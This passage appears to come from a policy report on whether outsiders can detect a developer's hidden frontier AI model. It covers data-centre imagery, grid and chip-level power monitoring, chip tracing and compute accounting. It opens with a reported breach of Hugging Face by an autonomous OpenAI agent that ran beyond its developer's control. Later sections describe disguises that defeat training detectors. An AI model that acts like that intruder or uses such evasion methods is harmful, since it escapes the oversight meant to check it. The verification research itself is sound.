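Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other people, is better placed than most victims to recognise an AI at work. It correctly concluded from more than 17,000 recorded events that the intruder was an autonomous agent. Yet it disclosed the breach "without knowing who was responsible", according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. It suggested that the model might be either a commercial one that somebody had tricked into ignoring its restrictions or an open-weight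 one, which anybody can download and run. Like the German navy, it looked for the cause among things it already knew about. Anyone collecting public reports of AI systems out of their developers' control would have had to list the source of this one as unknown.

OpenAI may also not have known at first that its models were responsible. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) cites a Reuters report that the company realised this only after Hugging Face's disclosure, when staff began to see signs in their own systems over the weekend of 18 and 19 July. OpenAI says its security team discovered the activity internally, but doesn't say when. If Reuters is right, an accident could expose a developer's secret before the developer knew there was anything to hide.

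Hugging Face had also gone to the police. With enough time and legal power, investigators might have traced accounts, payments or network addresses back to OpenAI. Identifying the model would have been harder, because matching an intruder's habits to a particular model requires examples of that model's work, and only the developer has those for a hidden model. The intruder's skill could still have been a clue, since an intruder that can do things no public model can do must be either a hidden model or very capable people. But to use that clue, investigators would have had to know the limits of every public model, including those whose restrictions someone had removed.

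An outside investigation would therefore most likely have identified the right company but the wrong model. One model involved was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released that same month. If the company had named only that one, outsiders would have had little reason to look for another. OpenAI volunteered that a more capable model had also taken part, and added a week later that this was a research prototype it had never meant to release. Even then, the list may have been incomplete. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told *Fortune* that the company had mentioned two models out of "a combination of different models".

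A developer determined to hide its best model would be less forthcoming, though lying about its part in a break-in could bring far worse legal trouble than keeping quiet about a product. Suppose its model caused four such accidents a year and outsiders traced one in ten of them to a hidden model. The formula for repeated use then gives about a 34% chance of exposure within a year. The company could reduce that chance by giving the model less freedom and checking more of its work, but this would slow the research.

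## Would electricity use and buildings show a hidden model?

The chips that run a hidden model need electricity and give off heat, however carefully the developer restrains the model. Both are indices in Jervis's sense, and anyone who buys a satellite picture can study them, but they are evidence of compute rather than ability.

### From fans to chips

Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how the group builds its public database of AI data centres. Its researchers hear of sites from company announcements, news reports and social media posts, and sometimes find one while looking for another. For example, a search for part of Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio also turned up Amazon and Microsoft buildings. In satellite pictures, they look for cooling equipment around the building or on its roof, a row of backup generators, and an electrical substation, a combination that warehouses and factories rarely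 have.

Local permits supply details that pictures can't. A company normally needs an air quality permit for diesel generators, and its application may state their number and power and who owns the site. Companies often apply under an unfamiliar name. Cleanview, a firm that sells data on energy projects, gives the example of Wildcat LLC, which belongs to Meta. Cleanview's *How we identified 500+ planned data centers* suggests that these false names don't work very well.

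Almost all the electricity a chip uses ends up as heat, so the cooling equipment shows roughly how much power the designers expected the computers to draw. Epoch AI collected the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and worked out how a unit's capacity depends on the number and size of its fans. One building at Google's site in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. From this the model puts the building's cooling capacity at 210.5 megawatts (MW). A permit gives the towers' water flow, which works out at 212 MW. Two more steps lead from cooling to chips:

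power for computing = cooling capacity ÷ cooling overhead

number of chips = power for computing ÷ power per chip

The cooling overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. The power per chip includes its share of the power used by the server and network, and it depends on the type of chip. The researchers seldom know the type, so they usually infer it from which chips the owner was buying about three months before the site opened.

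Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that the whole Omaha site has 237 MW of power for computing and computing capacity equal to about 199,000 Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip. By the third quarter of 2028, Epoch AI expects 395 MW and the equivalent of 904,000 H100s. Power would rise by two-thirds while computing capacity more than quadrupled, because newer chips do more work per watt. An outsider who tracked only the site's electricity use would miss most of the growth in computing capacity.

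Epoch AI's estimates of computing power should be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80% of the time. Occasionally they are far off. When the researchers applied their cooling-tower model to Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, they got an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts (GW), far too much for a building of that size. They later learned that the equipment was a different kind of cooler. Independent sources help to catch such mistakes. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, six estimates from permits, cooling, chips and other evidence ranged from 139 to 190 MW per building.

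### From chips to operations

Suppose analysts have found a site with 100,000 H100s. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) gives the rated power of a server with eight H100s as 10.2 kilowatts (kW), or about 1.3 kW per chip, so the servers would draw about 130 megawatts (MW). Epoch AI's usual allowances for other computing equipment and cooling bring the site's total to between 175 and 200 MW.

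An H100 can perform 989 trillion operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic. Training runs never reach this peak, because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. At 40% of the peak for 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, the site would perform:

100,000 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 3 × 10²⁶ operations

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists four proposals for international agreements that would ban training runs above a fixed size. The limit is 10²⁴ operations in one proposal, 10²⁵ in another and 10²⁷ in the other two. In three months, this site could exceed the two lower limits but not 10²⁷.

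If the company used 8-bit arithmetic, as Epoch AI believes most frontier training runs do, the peak rate and the calculated total would both double. That total is what the site could do, but no company uses all its compute on one model. In *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026) found that 82% of the computing behind Olmo 3, a family of open models they helped to build, went on experiments, failed runs and other development. They also cite an estimate by Denain and Wu, based on financial disclosures, that final training runs took only 10–23% of research compute spending at three major AI companies. At those shares, a finished model would account for between 3 × 10²⁵ and 7 × 10²⁵ of the site's operations.

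Better methods can improve a model as much as more chips can. Parshall estimates that algorithmic efficiency is currently improving about threefold a year. At that rate, a developer whose methods were a year ahead could get as much from 3 × 10²⁶ operations as its competitors would get from 9 × 10²⁶. This advantage would not be visible from above, and even a perfect count of the developer's chips would understate its model's capability.

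### How small a site could go unnoticed?

Public coverage of data centres has grown quickly. When Epoch AI's database launched in November 2025, it covered 13 American sites with about 15% of the AI computing capacity that chipmakers had delivered worldwide, according to *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. By 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the database covered 46%, with a plausible range of 30% to 79%. Its 99 sites have a combined capacity of 20.4 GW by Epoch AI's count, compared with New York City's peak demand of 11 GW.

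The missing half isn't necessarily hidden. Epoch AI began with the largest American sites and is still adding foreign ones. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* also quotes Epoch AI as saying that many data centres below 100 MW "could add up to significant levels of AI compute". Those sites may be too small for anyone to have looked for them yet.

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably detect sites down to about 10 MW, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. A site of that size needs large cooling towers or water-cooled chillers, but its computers fit into about 2,000 square metres. Only 3% of American commercial buildings with a floor area of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a row of towers beside such a small building is unusual. A 1 MW site can use the same type of chiller as a hospital or hotel. A 100 kW site fits in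 a 12-metre shipping container with ordinary air conditioning.

The evidence for the 10 MW figure is weak. It comes from one small test of a program that looks for data centres in satellite images. The program found every site above 10 MW and missed all four below it, but the largest of those four was only 3.2 MW, so the test doesn't show whether the program can find sites between 3.2 and 10 MW. Intelligence agencies with better images may be able to see smaller sites.

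These figures also assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. If an operator is determined to hide one, Koopmanschap and Barten think that sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents "cannot be ruled out", although the larger ones would be difficult to conceal. In 90 days such a site could perform between 3 × 10²⁵ and 3 × 10²⁶ operations. That would be a lot for a group with no other computers, but a frontier developer would gain little for the effort of hiding it, since Google's openly known site in Omaha already has about twice the capacity of the largest hidden site in that range.

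### What the power grid could add

Electricity companies may be able to find much smaller sites than satellites can. Parshall considers an installation of 16 H100s, which would draw about 26 kW including cooling, more than 20 average American homes use. It would stand out because it would run day and night. A typical business's average load is about half its peak, because most businesses close at night. In a sample of 796 buildings that averaged more than 50 kW, only six usually had a monthly average above 90% of the peak.

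There is a precedent in British Columbia, where illegal cannabis growers were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours of electricity a year by the early 2010s. Parshall estimates that there were about 4,000 sites at the peak, each drawing 20–40 kW. The province's electricity company, BC Hydro, looked for parts of its network where the power entering didn't match the power recorded by customers' meters. It eventually reduced the thefts by more than 80%.

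An installation is harder to find if it shares a meter with a much larger business. Inspectors may then have to visit possible hosts at random. Parshall estimates that a training run of 10²⁶ operations, finished within two years, would need about 131 installations of 16 chips, and that about 235,000 American sites could each hide one. The chance that *n* random visits would miss all of them is:

(1 − 131 ÷ 235,000)ⁿ

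This falls to 5% after about 5,300 visits, or 2,650 a year. The American workplace safety agency makes about 30,000 inspections a year, so the task is feasible if a government cares enough. In a less favourable case, with small installations inside very large hosts, Parshall's figure rises to about 6,700 visits a year. Both figures hold only if an inspector who visits the right building always finds the chips.

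The calculation depends on data that few outsiders can get. Parshall assumes trustworthy readings from local power lines, transformers or customers' own meters. About 85% of American commercial meters can already record use every 15 minutes or every hour, but the utilities hold the readings, and privacy law may restrict who sees them. Parshall also leaves out sites that generate their own power off the grid, and assumes that inspectors are already checking known data centres under a treaty.

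That last assumption matters most for a hidden model. Searching the grid for secret sites would be useful against a smuggler or a banned project, but a leading developer has no reason to scatter its chips across 131 buildings owned by other people when it can run the model in its own data centre.

### Can power show what the chips are doing?

In the usual method of training, thousands of chips each process a share of the data, then pause to exchange results before any can start the next step. This cycle takes about a second, and power drops by about 30% during the exchange. Power use is less regular during inference because requests arrive and finish at different times. Measurements in *LLM-PowerTrace* (2026) show a related difference on a smaller scale. Power drops sharply each time engineers save a copy of a model they are fine-tuning (training further), but it rises and falls without these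 large regular drops when the model answers a steady stream of requests.

A meter at the entrance to a data centre might pick up the one-second beat. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested the idea on simulated data. The beat drifts as chips heat up or slow down, so they borrowed a technique from sonar and gravitational-wave astronomy that can follow a wandering tone. They cut a five-minute recording into overlapping 16-second frames and measure how strong each frequency is in each frame. A program then searches for the best path from frame to frame:

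score = (total strength along the path − penalty for its jumps) ÷ number of frames

A training run scores high because its power use has a strong, regular pattern whose frequency changes slowly. Inference produces only scattered frequency peaks, and connecting them requires large jumps that sharply lower the score. In one example, inference scored 0.73, below the alarm threshold of about 0.91.

The method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with false alarms in 1% of inference recordings. One alarm is therefore very strong evidence that a site is training a model rather than serving customers, with a likelihood ratio of about 96. The false-alarm rate is still too high for constant monitoring, because a day has 288 five-minute periods and a site running only inference would set off about three alarms. Kimpson and colleagues deal with this by combining the results over many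 hours. A simpler test that looked for a beat at one fixed frequency caught 98% of perfectly steady runs but only 23% after moderate drift.

They also tried eight general forms of disguise. Most barely affected detection, but two extreme versions of one approach hid more than half of the five-minute recordings. In small-scale tests, these versions needed 93% and 267% more compute to train an equally good model. After a full day of monitoring, the version that needed 93% more compute escaped detection in 13% of runs, at a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per run. Most of those runs would probably have stayed hidden however long the monitoring continued. Few developers would want to use almost twice the compute for roughly a one-in-eight chance of escaping detection. However, the compute estimates come from a model with only 30 million parameters and may be quite different for frontier models.

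*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) reports power measurements from one Nvidia H200 chip. A probe clamped around the chip's power cables took ten million readings a second while the chip ran 17 open models and 25 tasks unrelated to AI. A classifier used five-second recordings to distinguish training, inference and other computing with 97% accuracy, even for models that were not in its training data. Training was easiest to recognise when the chip updated the model's internal numbers, which never happens during inference.

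Gargiulo and Kulp tested four disguises, which reduced training speed by 28–69%, so the same training would take 1.4 to 3.3 times as long. They tested the classifier on each disguise after training it on the other three. It caught at least 99% of the recordings for three of the disguises but only 48–88% for the fourth, until an extra rule raised that to at least 98%. Two years earlier, Scher and Thiergart (2024) were much less optimistic in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. They thought that classifying a chip's work from its power use was "likely difficult" against a well-resourced state, but more feasible if inspectors had temporary access to the code.

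Another approach avoids guessing what cheating looks like by flagging any departure from permitted work. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded a chip's supply current while it did only its permitted work, then flagged anything that looked different. The check flagged at least 99.9% of the recordings that contained hidden training, and it caught all 188 episodes in a day-long test, usually within a few seconds. It raised one false alarm in almost nine hours. But an operator who corrupted the original recording could make the check miss training without any sign that it had failed.

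A check like this could help inspectors find a hidden model by flagging whatever a company had not declared. To find one among ordinary chatbots, though, it would need to tell one model's inference from another's. Kimpson's AI recordings all came from one small model design, so they provide little evidence of whether it could.

### Who would need a meter, and where?

The more a measurement can establish about the work, the closer its owner has to get to the chips.

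| Evidence | Where it comes from | Access needed | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite pictures and permits (Epoch AI) | Outside the site | None | The size of the site and a rough number of chips |
| Readings every 15 minutes or every hour (Parshall) | Customers' meters or local power lines | The utility's help or a legal order | How much power a customer uses, and how steadily |
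| At least two readings a second (Kimpson and colleagues) | The site's or rack's power supply | A protected meter that the inspector controls | Whether a large training run of the usual kind is under way |
| Very fast readings from a probe (Gargiulo and Kulp) | The power cables of a single chip | Physical access to the server | Whether that chip is training, doing inference or running something else |

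Existing utility records can't show the repeated rise and fall in power use during training. A 15-minute average covers about 900 one-second cycles, so the peaks and dips cancel out. According to Parshall, the meter measures voltage and current thousands of times a second, but it adds the results to a running total and discards the individual readings. Some newer meters could keep more detail, but Parshall found no American utility that streamed readings more than once a second from commercial meters, apart from pilot projects.

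Even one reading a second would be too slow for the simulated method, whose detection rate fell to 33% at that speed. With a meter that reported often but averaged each reading over a full second, the method caught only 32% of runs. An inspector would therefore need to choose the meter, own it and protect it from tampering.

The right place for the meter may also change. Sudden swings in a data centre's load can trouble the grid, so an operator may have a legitimate reason to install equipment that smooths them. If the smoothing is strong enough, a meter at the site's entrance will no longer detect the swings, and the inspector will need another one closer to the chips. Journalists, investors and competitors can't arrange this kind of metering. A government could, but it would need either the company's consent or the legal power to insist, and a foreign government would probably need a treaty.

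### Reinforcement learning looks much like a busy chatbot

The simulated method suits pretraining, where the chips work in sync. It suits reinforcement learning, the practice stage, less well, because the model has to write answers before it can learn from them, and writing answers is inference.

Morrison and colleagues found that generating practice answers took 87% of the energy in the part of later-stage training specific to the largest Olmo 3 reasoning model. They describe the system that generated them as "functionally identical to large-scale inference deployment". Its chips drew about 600 watts each, while the chips that updated the model averaged only 130–220 watts because they spent about three-quarters of the time waiting for answers.

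In reinforcement learning, the share of time spent generating answers depends on how engineers organise the work. Gholipour et al. (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, timed a system that finished each batch of answers before learning from it. Generation took 49% of the time, or 58% when the answers contained longer reasoning. Sharma, Vegesna and Zhang (2026), in *Energy-Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, describe three common arrangements: generation and training can take turns on the same chips, take turns on separate groups of chips, or run at the same time on separate groups. Taking turns would leave some rhythm in the power use, but running both at once may leave no clear alternation for a meter to detect.

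Where a rhythm exists, it may be much too slow for the simulated method, which looks for a beat that repeats every 0.6 to 3.3 seconds. The Olmo 3 reasoning models' practice answers averaged more than 10,000 tokens, so at an assumed 50 tokens a second, a typical answer would take over three minutes. The chips that update the model might still have a faster beat while they work. In the simulations, the method found ordinary training even when it made up only a fifth of the load. But for the largest Olmo 3 reasoning model, the updates used at most 13% of the stage's energy, a smaller share than Kimpson and colleagues tested. They also say their method doesn't cover training in which the chips don't keep in step.

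On a meter for the whole site, reinforcement learning could easily look like a busy chatbot, because both are mostly inference. This is a serious gap, since a developer could make large gains through reinforcement learning without a new pretraining run. Research done by the finished model would be just as hard to spot, because writing code and planning experiments are also inference. A probe on every chip might make the reinforcement learning easier to detect, since it could pick out the few chips that were updating the model.

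### A known building with unknown work inside

A well-known developer only needs to hide what runs in its data centres, not the data centres themselves. Its investors expect it to build, its permits are in order, and its existing products explain the electricity use. Outsiders often can't even tell which company is using the chips. Epoch AI lists Google DeepMind as the user of the Omaha site but marks this as "speculative", and says deals to rent computing from companies such as Oracle and Amazon are often secret.

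Watching the building more closely helps only a little. The satellite company SatVu told DataCentreNews UK that its thermal images show activity by day and night at a resolution of 3.5 metres. They could reveal that a supposedly unfinished site was already running, or that a busy one had gone quiet. But they couldn't reveal a hidden model, because a chip gives off the same heat whether it is serving customers or running that model's experiments.

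A site's total power use could hide a large secret project. AI data centres typically average 60–80% of their power capacity, according to Epoch AI, because of idle time and maintenance. On a 1,000 MW site, the difference between 60% and 80% is 200 MW, about enough to run 100,000 H100s and their cooling. A developer could therefore add a project of 3 × 10²⁶ operations every three months while keeping the site's power use within its normal range. It could also switch chips from public products to the hidden model without changing the total.

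Even a meter that detected training perfectly would provide little evidence of a hidden model, because frontier developers train models nearly all the time. In an invented example, a company would show signs of training on 99% of days if it had a hidden model and on 97% of days if it did not. The likelihood ratio is then 0.99 ÷ 0.97, or 1.02, so seeing training would be almost no evidence of a hidden model. The meter would be valuable if the company had promised to stop training, or had declared that a particular site only served customers, because signs of training could then show that the company had lied.

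Buildings are better evidence of what a developer cannot be doing than of what it is doing. A company with access to only 100,000 H100s could not secretly be running a project that needed a million. Outsiders can also foresee some growth, because companies clear land and put up roofs well before they install the chips. The largest single site's computing power has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. A developer far below that pace would have to rent capacity elsewhere or rely on better methods to keep up. A developer that matches it would have ample computing power for a hidden model, so its buildings could not rule one out.

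## Would chip purchases and unexplained computing show it?

Outsiders who can't tell what a data centre's chips are doing can instead try to count the chips that manufacturers sell, work out who has them, and check whether a developer has more than its known work requires. The first step is relatively easy because very few companies can make the chips.

### A short list of manufacturers

Nvidia designs most of the chips that OpenAI uses, while Google and Amazon design chips of their own. All of them depend on a handful of suppliers, which Koopmanschap and Barten list. Taiwan's TSMC manufactures almost all advanced processors. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor and feeds it data. TSMC also dominates the advanced packaging that joins the processor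 to its memory, and no competitor can match its scale and quality.

Chips for a secret fleet would come from the same few factories as everyone else's. Memory makes up 63% of the cost of an AI chip's components, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, so a very large batch of chips would also require a very large order from one of the three memory companies. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could build a secret factory for frontier AI chips today because it would be too big and complex.

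Outsiders can use sellers' accounts and analysts' reports to estimate how many chips factories make. In Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Somala and You estimate that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, with as much computing capacity as 2 million H100s. A developer that stops releasing models still needs chips, so this evidence would still be available. But finding out who is using the chips is much harder than finding out how many were made.

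### Chips without a known owner

Using Epoch AI's data, Koopmanschap and Barten count 20.2 million AI chips worldwide. Researchers have traced 15.7 million of them, or 78%, to the companies that own them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, 1.12 million went to Chinese buyers and 3.36 million went to smaller known companies and unknown ones. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that more research could trace many of these too, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for.

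They treat that million as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. If the chips were as powerful as H100s on average, they would provide more than half the computing power OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. But there is no sign that one owner has them all, and a cluster of that size would need buildings large enough to find in satellite images.

Epoch AI's "Other" category of chip buyers includes dozens of smaller cloud companies. It also includes "sovereign AI" projects supported by governments outside the United States. These projects made up about 15% of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025. Some ordinary companies buy chips to keep their data private, and national laboratories buy them for science. Chips can also seem to be missing because Nvidia records a sale when it delivers to its immediate customer, which may be a server assembler, and the chips may not be in use for months. The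 size of the category probably reflects gaps in public records more than deliberate hiding.

Traced chips matter more than untraced ones when a developer is hiding a model. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the capacity they use and rent the rest, mostly from these companies. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts a rented chip under the cloud company's name, so even a perfect list of owners would not show how many chips Anthropic was using. A developer would also have plenty of chips to rent, since the five best-equipped developers together probably used less than half of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI.

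### Smuggled, resold and rented chips

American law restricts the sale of advanced AI chips to China, and recent attempts to evade it show how easily sellers lose track of their chips. *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) describes four federal cases since 2025 in which shell companies and false paperwork were used to move hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips. *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* (Dent, 2026) reports that American officials found gaps in Nvidia's checks on its customers. *DOJ urged to investigate Nvidia over China chip smuggling* (2026) reports that 15 national security and AI policy specialists asked the Justice Department in November to find out whether Nvidia had kept selling to customers after seeing evidence of smuggling, or had "deliberately blinded itself".

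A local buyer may also have foreign owners. CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* reported that both companies have Chinese owners. Some of the Chinese-owned firms in that investigation had leased or resold chips to companies in Southeast Asia, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026). Once a chip is leased or resold, the manufacturer's records no longer show who is using it.

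The quantities in the court cases are small by a frontier developer's standards. At an assumed price of $40,000 a chip, $500 million buys 12,500 chips, less than 1% of OpenAI's fleet. The true total must be higher, since the cases cover only smugglers who were caught. Smuggling is mainly a reason to be careful about foreign developers, whose legal purchases may understate how many chips they have. A leading American developer can legally buy or rent as many chips as it can afford.

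Renting on that scale is hard to hide completely. Nvidia disclosed in its annual report that an unnamed "AI research and deployment company" contributed a meaningful amount of Nvidia's revenue by renting computing from Nvidia's customers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) concludes that this was very likely OpenAI, which describes itself in those words. The disclosure came from a company two steps up the supply chain, and it shows only that OpenAI rents a great many chips, which was already well known, not what it does with them.

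### Subtracting the known work

If outsiders can estimate a developer's total compute, they can try to find a hidden model by elimination:

unexplained compute = total − serving public products − ordinary research

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer has 100 units of compute and an analyst estimates that serving customers takes 50. That leaves 50, which looks like a lot for research. But if the estimate could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, serving could take anywhere from 25 to 100 units, leaving between 0 and 75 for everything else, including ordinary research. If the developer were really using 50 units for customers, 30 for ordinary research and 20 for a hidden programme, the analyst could not detect the programme from these figures, because 20 units is less than the possible error in the serving estimate.

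A factor of two is a realistic assumption. An analyst may know roughly how many people use a chatbot, but not how long its answers are, how large the model is, or how many requests each chip handles at once. These also change quickly. Epoch AI reports that the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by between 9 and 900 times a year, depending on the level. Even at the slowest rate, the cost halves in less than four months. An analyst using last spring's figures could therefore greatly overestimate how many chips a developer's customers were using.

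A company's products also don't need a fixed amount of compute. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that the industry wasn't buying enough to meet demand, even though the largest cloud companies expected to spend nearly $700 billion that year. In a shortage, a developer can give customers less compute by slowing down answers or tightening usage limits, and customers can't tell whether it has run out of chips or moved them to another project.

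Ordinary research is no easier to pin down, because final training runs are only a small part of it. To compare a single run with a developer's whole research budget, Epoch AI converts the size of the run into money. The method in Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* is:

cost = operations ÷ (peak operations per second × share of peak achieved × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

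Epoch AI puts Grok 4's training run at 5 × 10²⁶ operations. A run of that size would cost about $1.1 billion on chips with a peak of 989 trillion operations a second, working at 25% of that peak and costing an assumed $2 an hour each. OpenAI spent about $8 billion on research compute in 2025, so a secret run of that size would have used about a seventh of that budget, and a few cancelled experiments would be enough to explain the spending.

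The normal amount of research is also rising. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, had recently been doubling about every month. Analysts should now expect heavy internal use of AI at any frontier developer, so it is no longer the striking clue it would once have been.

### What the published estimates can support

The best public figures for the first two terms come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) and its supporting documentation. The figures cover all the compute five American developers were using for research, training and inference at the end of 2025.

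| Developer | Central estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Main basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Power capacity that OpenAI disclosed |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google's chips, multiplied by a partly guessed share |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | A power figure from an OpenAI memo to investors |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta's chips, multiplied by a partly guessed share |
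| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | Largely its own data centres |

OpenAI's figure is one of the firmer ones. The company said it was using 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI converted this into chips by assuming that OpenAI's purchases matched the mix Nvidia was selling. A second calculation, from a reported $16.3 billion of spending on cloud computing, gave 1.64 million, only 6% lower. The methods agreed less well for the end of 2024, when the spending-based estimate was about a third higher. A developer with something to hide could stop disclosing its power capacity, and outsiders would then have to rely on the weaker, spending-based method.

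Estimates of Anthropic's power capacity show what an unexplained gap might look like. The main source is a memo from OpenAI, a competitor that may have had its own reasons for choosing the number. The memo put Anthropic's capacity at about three-quarters of OpenAI's, but reports of the two companies' spending suggest a ratio of only 42%. Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year or paid less for its chips, but Epoch AI can't tell which.

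Google DeepMind's computing is hard to track through chip purchases because its parent company owns the chips. Google had about 3.4 million H100-equivalents in operation, which it divided among DeepMind, cloud customers, advertising systems and other services. Epoch AI estimates that DeepMind's share was between 32% and 67%. That range spans 1.2 million H100-equivalents, about as much as Anthropic's entire fleet. Google could move a very large project between DeepMind and its other operations without changing its chip purchases.

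The published figures also divide some of these totals between research and serving customers. OpenAI split its compute about evenly between the two in 2025, which puts about 900,000 H100-equivalents on research. Research had taken a larger share the year before. For Anthropic, Epoch AI uses press reports that the company spent $4.1 billion on training its models in 2025. Anthropic made a 40% gross profit on $4.5 billion of revenue, so serving customers cost roughly $2.7 billion and research took about 60% of its computing bill. An analyst who subtracted the serving half of OpenAI's compute would have about 900,000 chips' worth left over and no reason for suspicion, because that amount is normal for a leading developer's research.

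These shares can't be used to detect deliberate deception, either. They come from financial reporting, not from monitoring the chips, and an accountant would presumably record a hidden model's work as research. They are also going out of date. Anthropic's computing and infrastructure bill for the third quarter of 2026 alone was almost $10 billion, more than for the whole of 2025. With growth this fast, even a small share of the current fleet can be a lot of compute. OpenAI's entire fleet at the end of 2024, about 386,000 H100-equivalents, would have been only 22% of its fleet a year later. The invented hidden programme, which uses 20 units in 100, could therefore be nearly as large as the company's whole fleet a year earlier.

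### Which records would narrow the range?

The table uses the same invented developer to show how much each kind of record would help. The first row allows for an error of 25 units in the total, which is close to Epoch AI's range for OpenAI, and assumes ordinary research uses between 20 and 40 units. Each later row adds a record that outsiders don't normally have.

| Evidence available | Total | Serving | Ordinary research | Unexplained |
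|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public estimates | 75–125 | 25–100 | 20–40 | 0–80 |
| Also a list of chips and metered power | 95–105 | 25–100 | 20–40 | 0–60 |
| Also records of customers' requests | 95–105 | 45–55 | 20–40 | 0–40 |
| Also logs of research jobs | 95–105 | 45–55 | 25–35 | 5–35 |

These ranges assume that every error points the same way, so a more careful calculation would narrow them somewhat. Even so, the analyst can be sure that something is missing only in the last row, where someone has already opened the company's research logs. An inspector with that access might do better to examine the jobs directly than to subtract them.

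Cloud companies are the outsiders best placed to improve on public estimates. They know how many chips they rent to a developer, and some of them also serve its models. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell access to Claude, and Epoch AI estimates that customers who buy through them provided 20–25% of Anthropic's inference revenue in 2025 and used about 10% of its compute. A cloud company that measures how many chips it uses to serve these customers could multiply by four or five to estimate how many Anthropic needs for all its customers. That should be far more accurate than a guess based on the number of users. But the cloud company earns money from the developer, so it has a strong commercial reason to keep the estimate private.

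*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a more rigorous form of subtraction that governments could require under a treaty, with inspectors to carry it out. The developer declares every large job it has run. Power meters and other sensors give an independent estimate of how much work the chips did, and the declared jobs have to add up to that total. To stop the developer from padding the list, inspectors rerun samples of the declared work on computers they trust and check that the results match. They also interview staff, who may know about undeclared jobs.

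Much of this equipment doesn't exist yet. One unsolved problem is predicting how much power a given job should use. Without that prediction, a developer could use extra power for other work and claim that its chips had been running inefficiently. Baker and colleagues think developers will probably be able to evade the methods that rely on chips and sensors until much more research is done, whereas interviews and whistleblower programmes could start with little preparation.

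### Could better algorithms replace new chips?

The method so far depends on a hidden programme using a noticeable amount of compute. But better algorithms can substitute for extra chips, so a developer with good enough ideas might move far ahead without buying any.

Efficiency gains could make room for a hidden programme. Epoch AI estimates that the amount of AI agents' work the world's chips can handle grew 4.6 times in a year, while their raw computing capacity grew only 2.6 times. Each unit of compute could then do about 1.8 times as much of this work as before. If the invented developer got the same improvement and its customers' demand stayed level, it could serve them with 28 units instead of 50, freeing 22 units, enough for the whole hidden programme, without buying anything. Some of the improvement may come from newer chips, in which case a developer that bought none would save less.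 Axios also notes that use has been rising faster than efficiency, so a developer that gave the freed chips to a secret project would be turning away paying customers.

The usual reply is that finding better algorithms takes compute, because researchers have to test many ideas, most of which fail. The large share of research compute used for experiments supports this. It is a good argument against a small, obscure company getting far ahead by cleverness alone. It is weaker against a leading developer, which already has hundreds of thousands of chips for experiments and doesn't need to add more that outsiders could notice.

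Staying level with competitors on a fixed number of chips would still be difficult. Suppose that competitors' compute grows 2.6 times in a year, in line with the world total, and that everyone's methods become three times as efficient, which is Parshall's estimate of the current rate. The competitors can then do 7.8 times as much as before:

2.6 × 3 = 7.8

A developer that bought no chips would gain only the factor of three from a year's improvement in its methods. If it had been using half its chips for research and stopped serving customers to use them all, it would reach six, which is still not enough to keep up. It could keep up if its hidden model doubled the pace of improvement, because two years' progress in one would make its methods nine times as efficient. So a developer with a flat chip count could be pulling ahead, but only if AI was already greatly speeding up its research and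 its experiments didn't run short of compute.

Nobody knows whether they would. A strong model might choose experiments so well that the company needed fewer of them, or it might produce good ideas faster than the company could test them, which would make every extra chip more valuable. Outsiders would be more likely to notice the second. Suppose the invented developer grew from 100 units to 400 while its public products and their use hardly changed. Serving would still take between 25 and 100, so at least 300 units would be doing something else, which is more than any plausible error could account for. That would be strong evidence of an enormous internal effort, but an analyst would see the same number of chips if most of the research had failed.

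## What would company accounts and AI laws force into the open?

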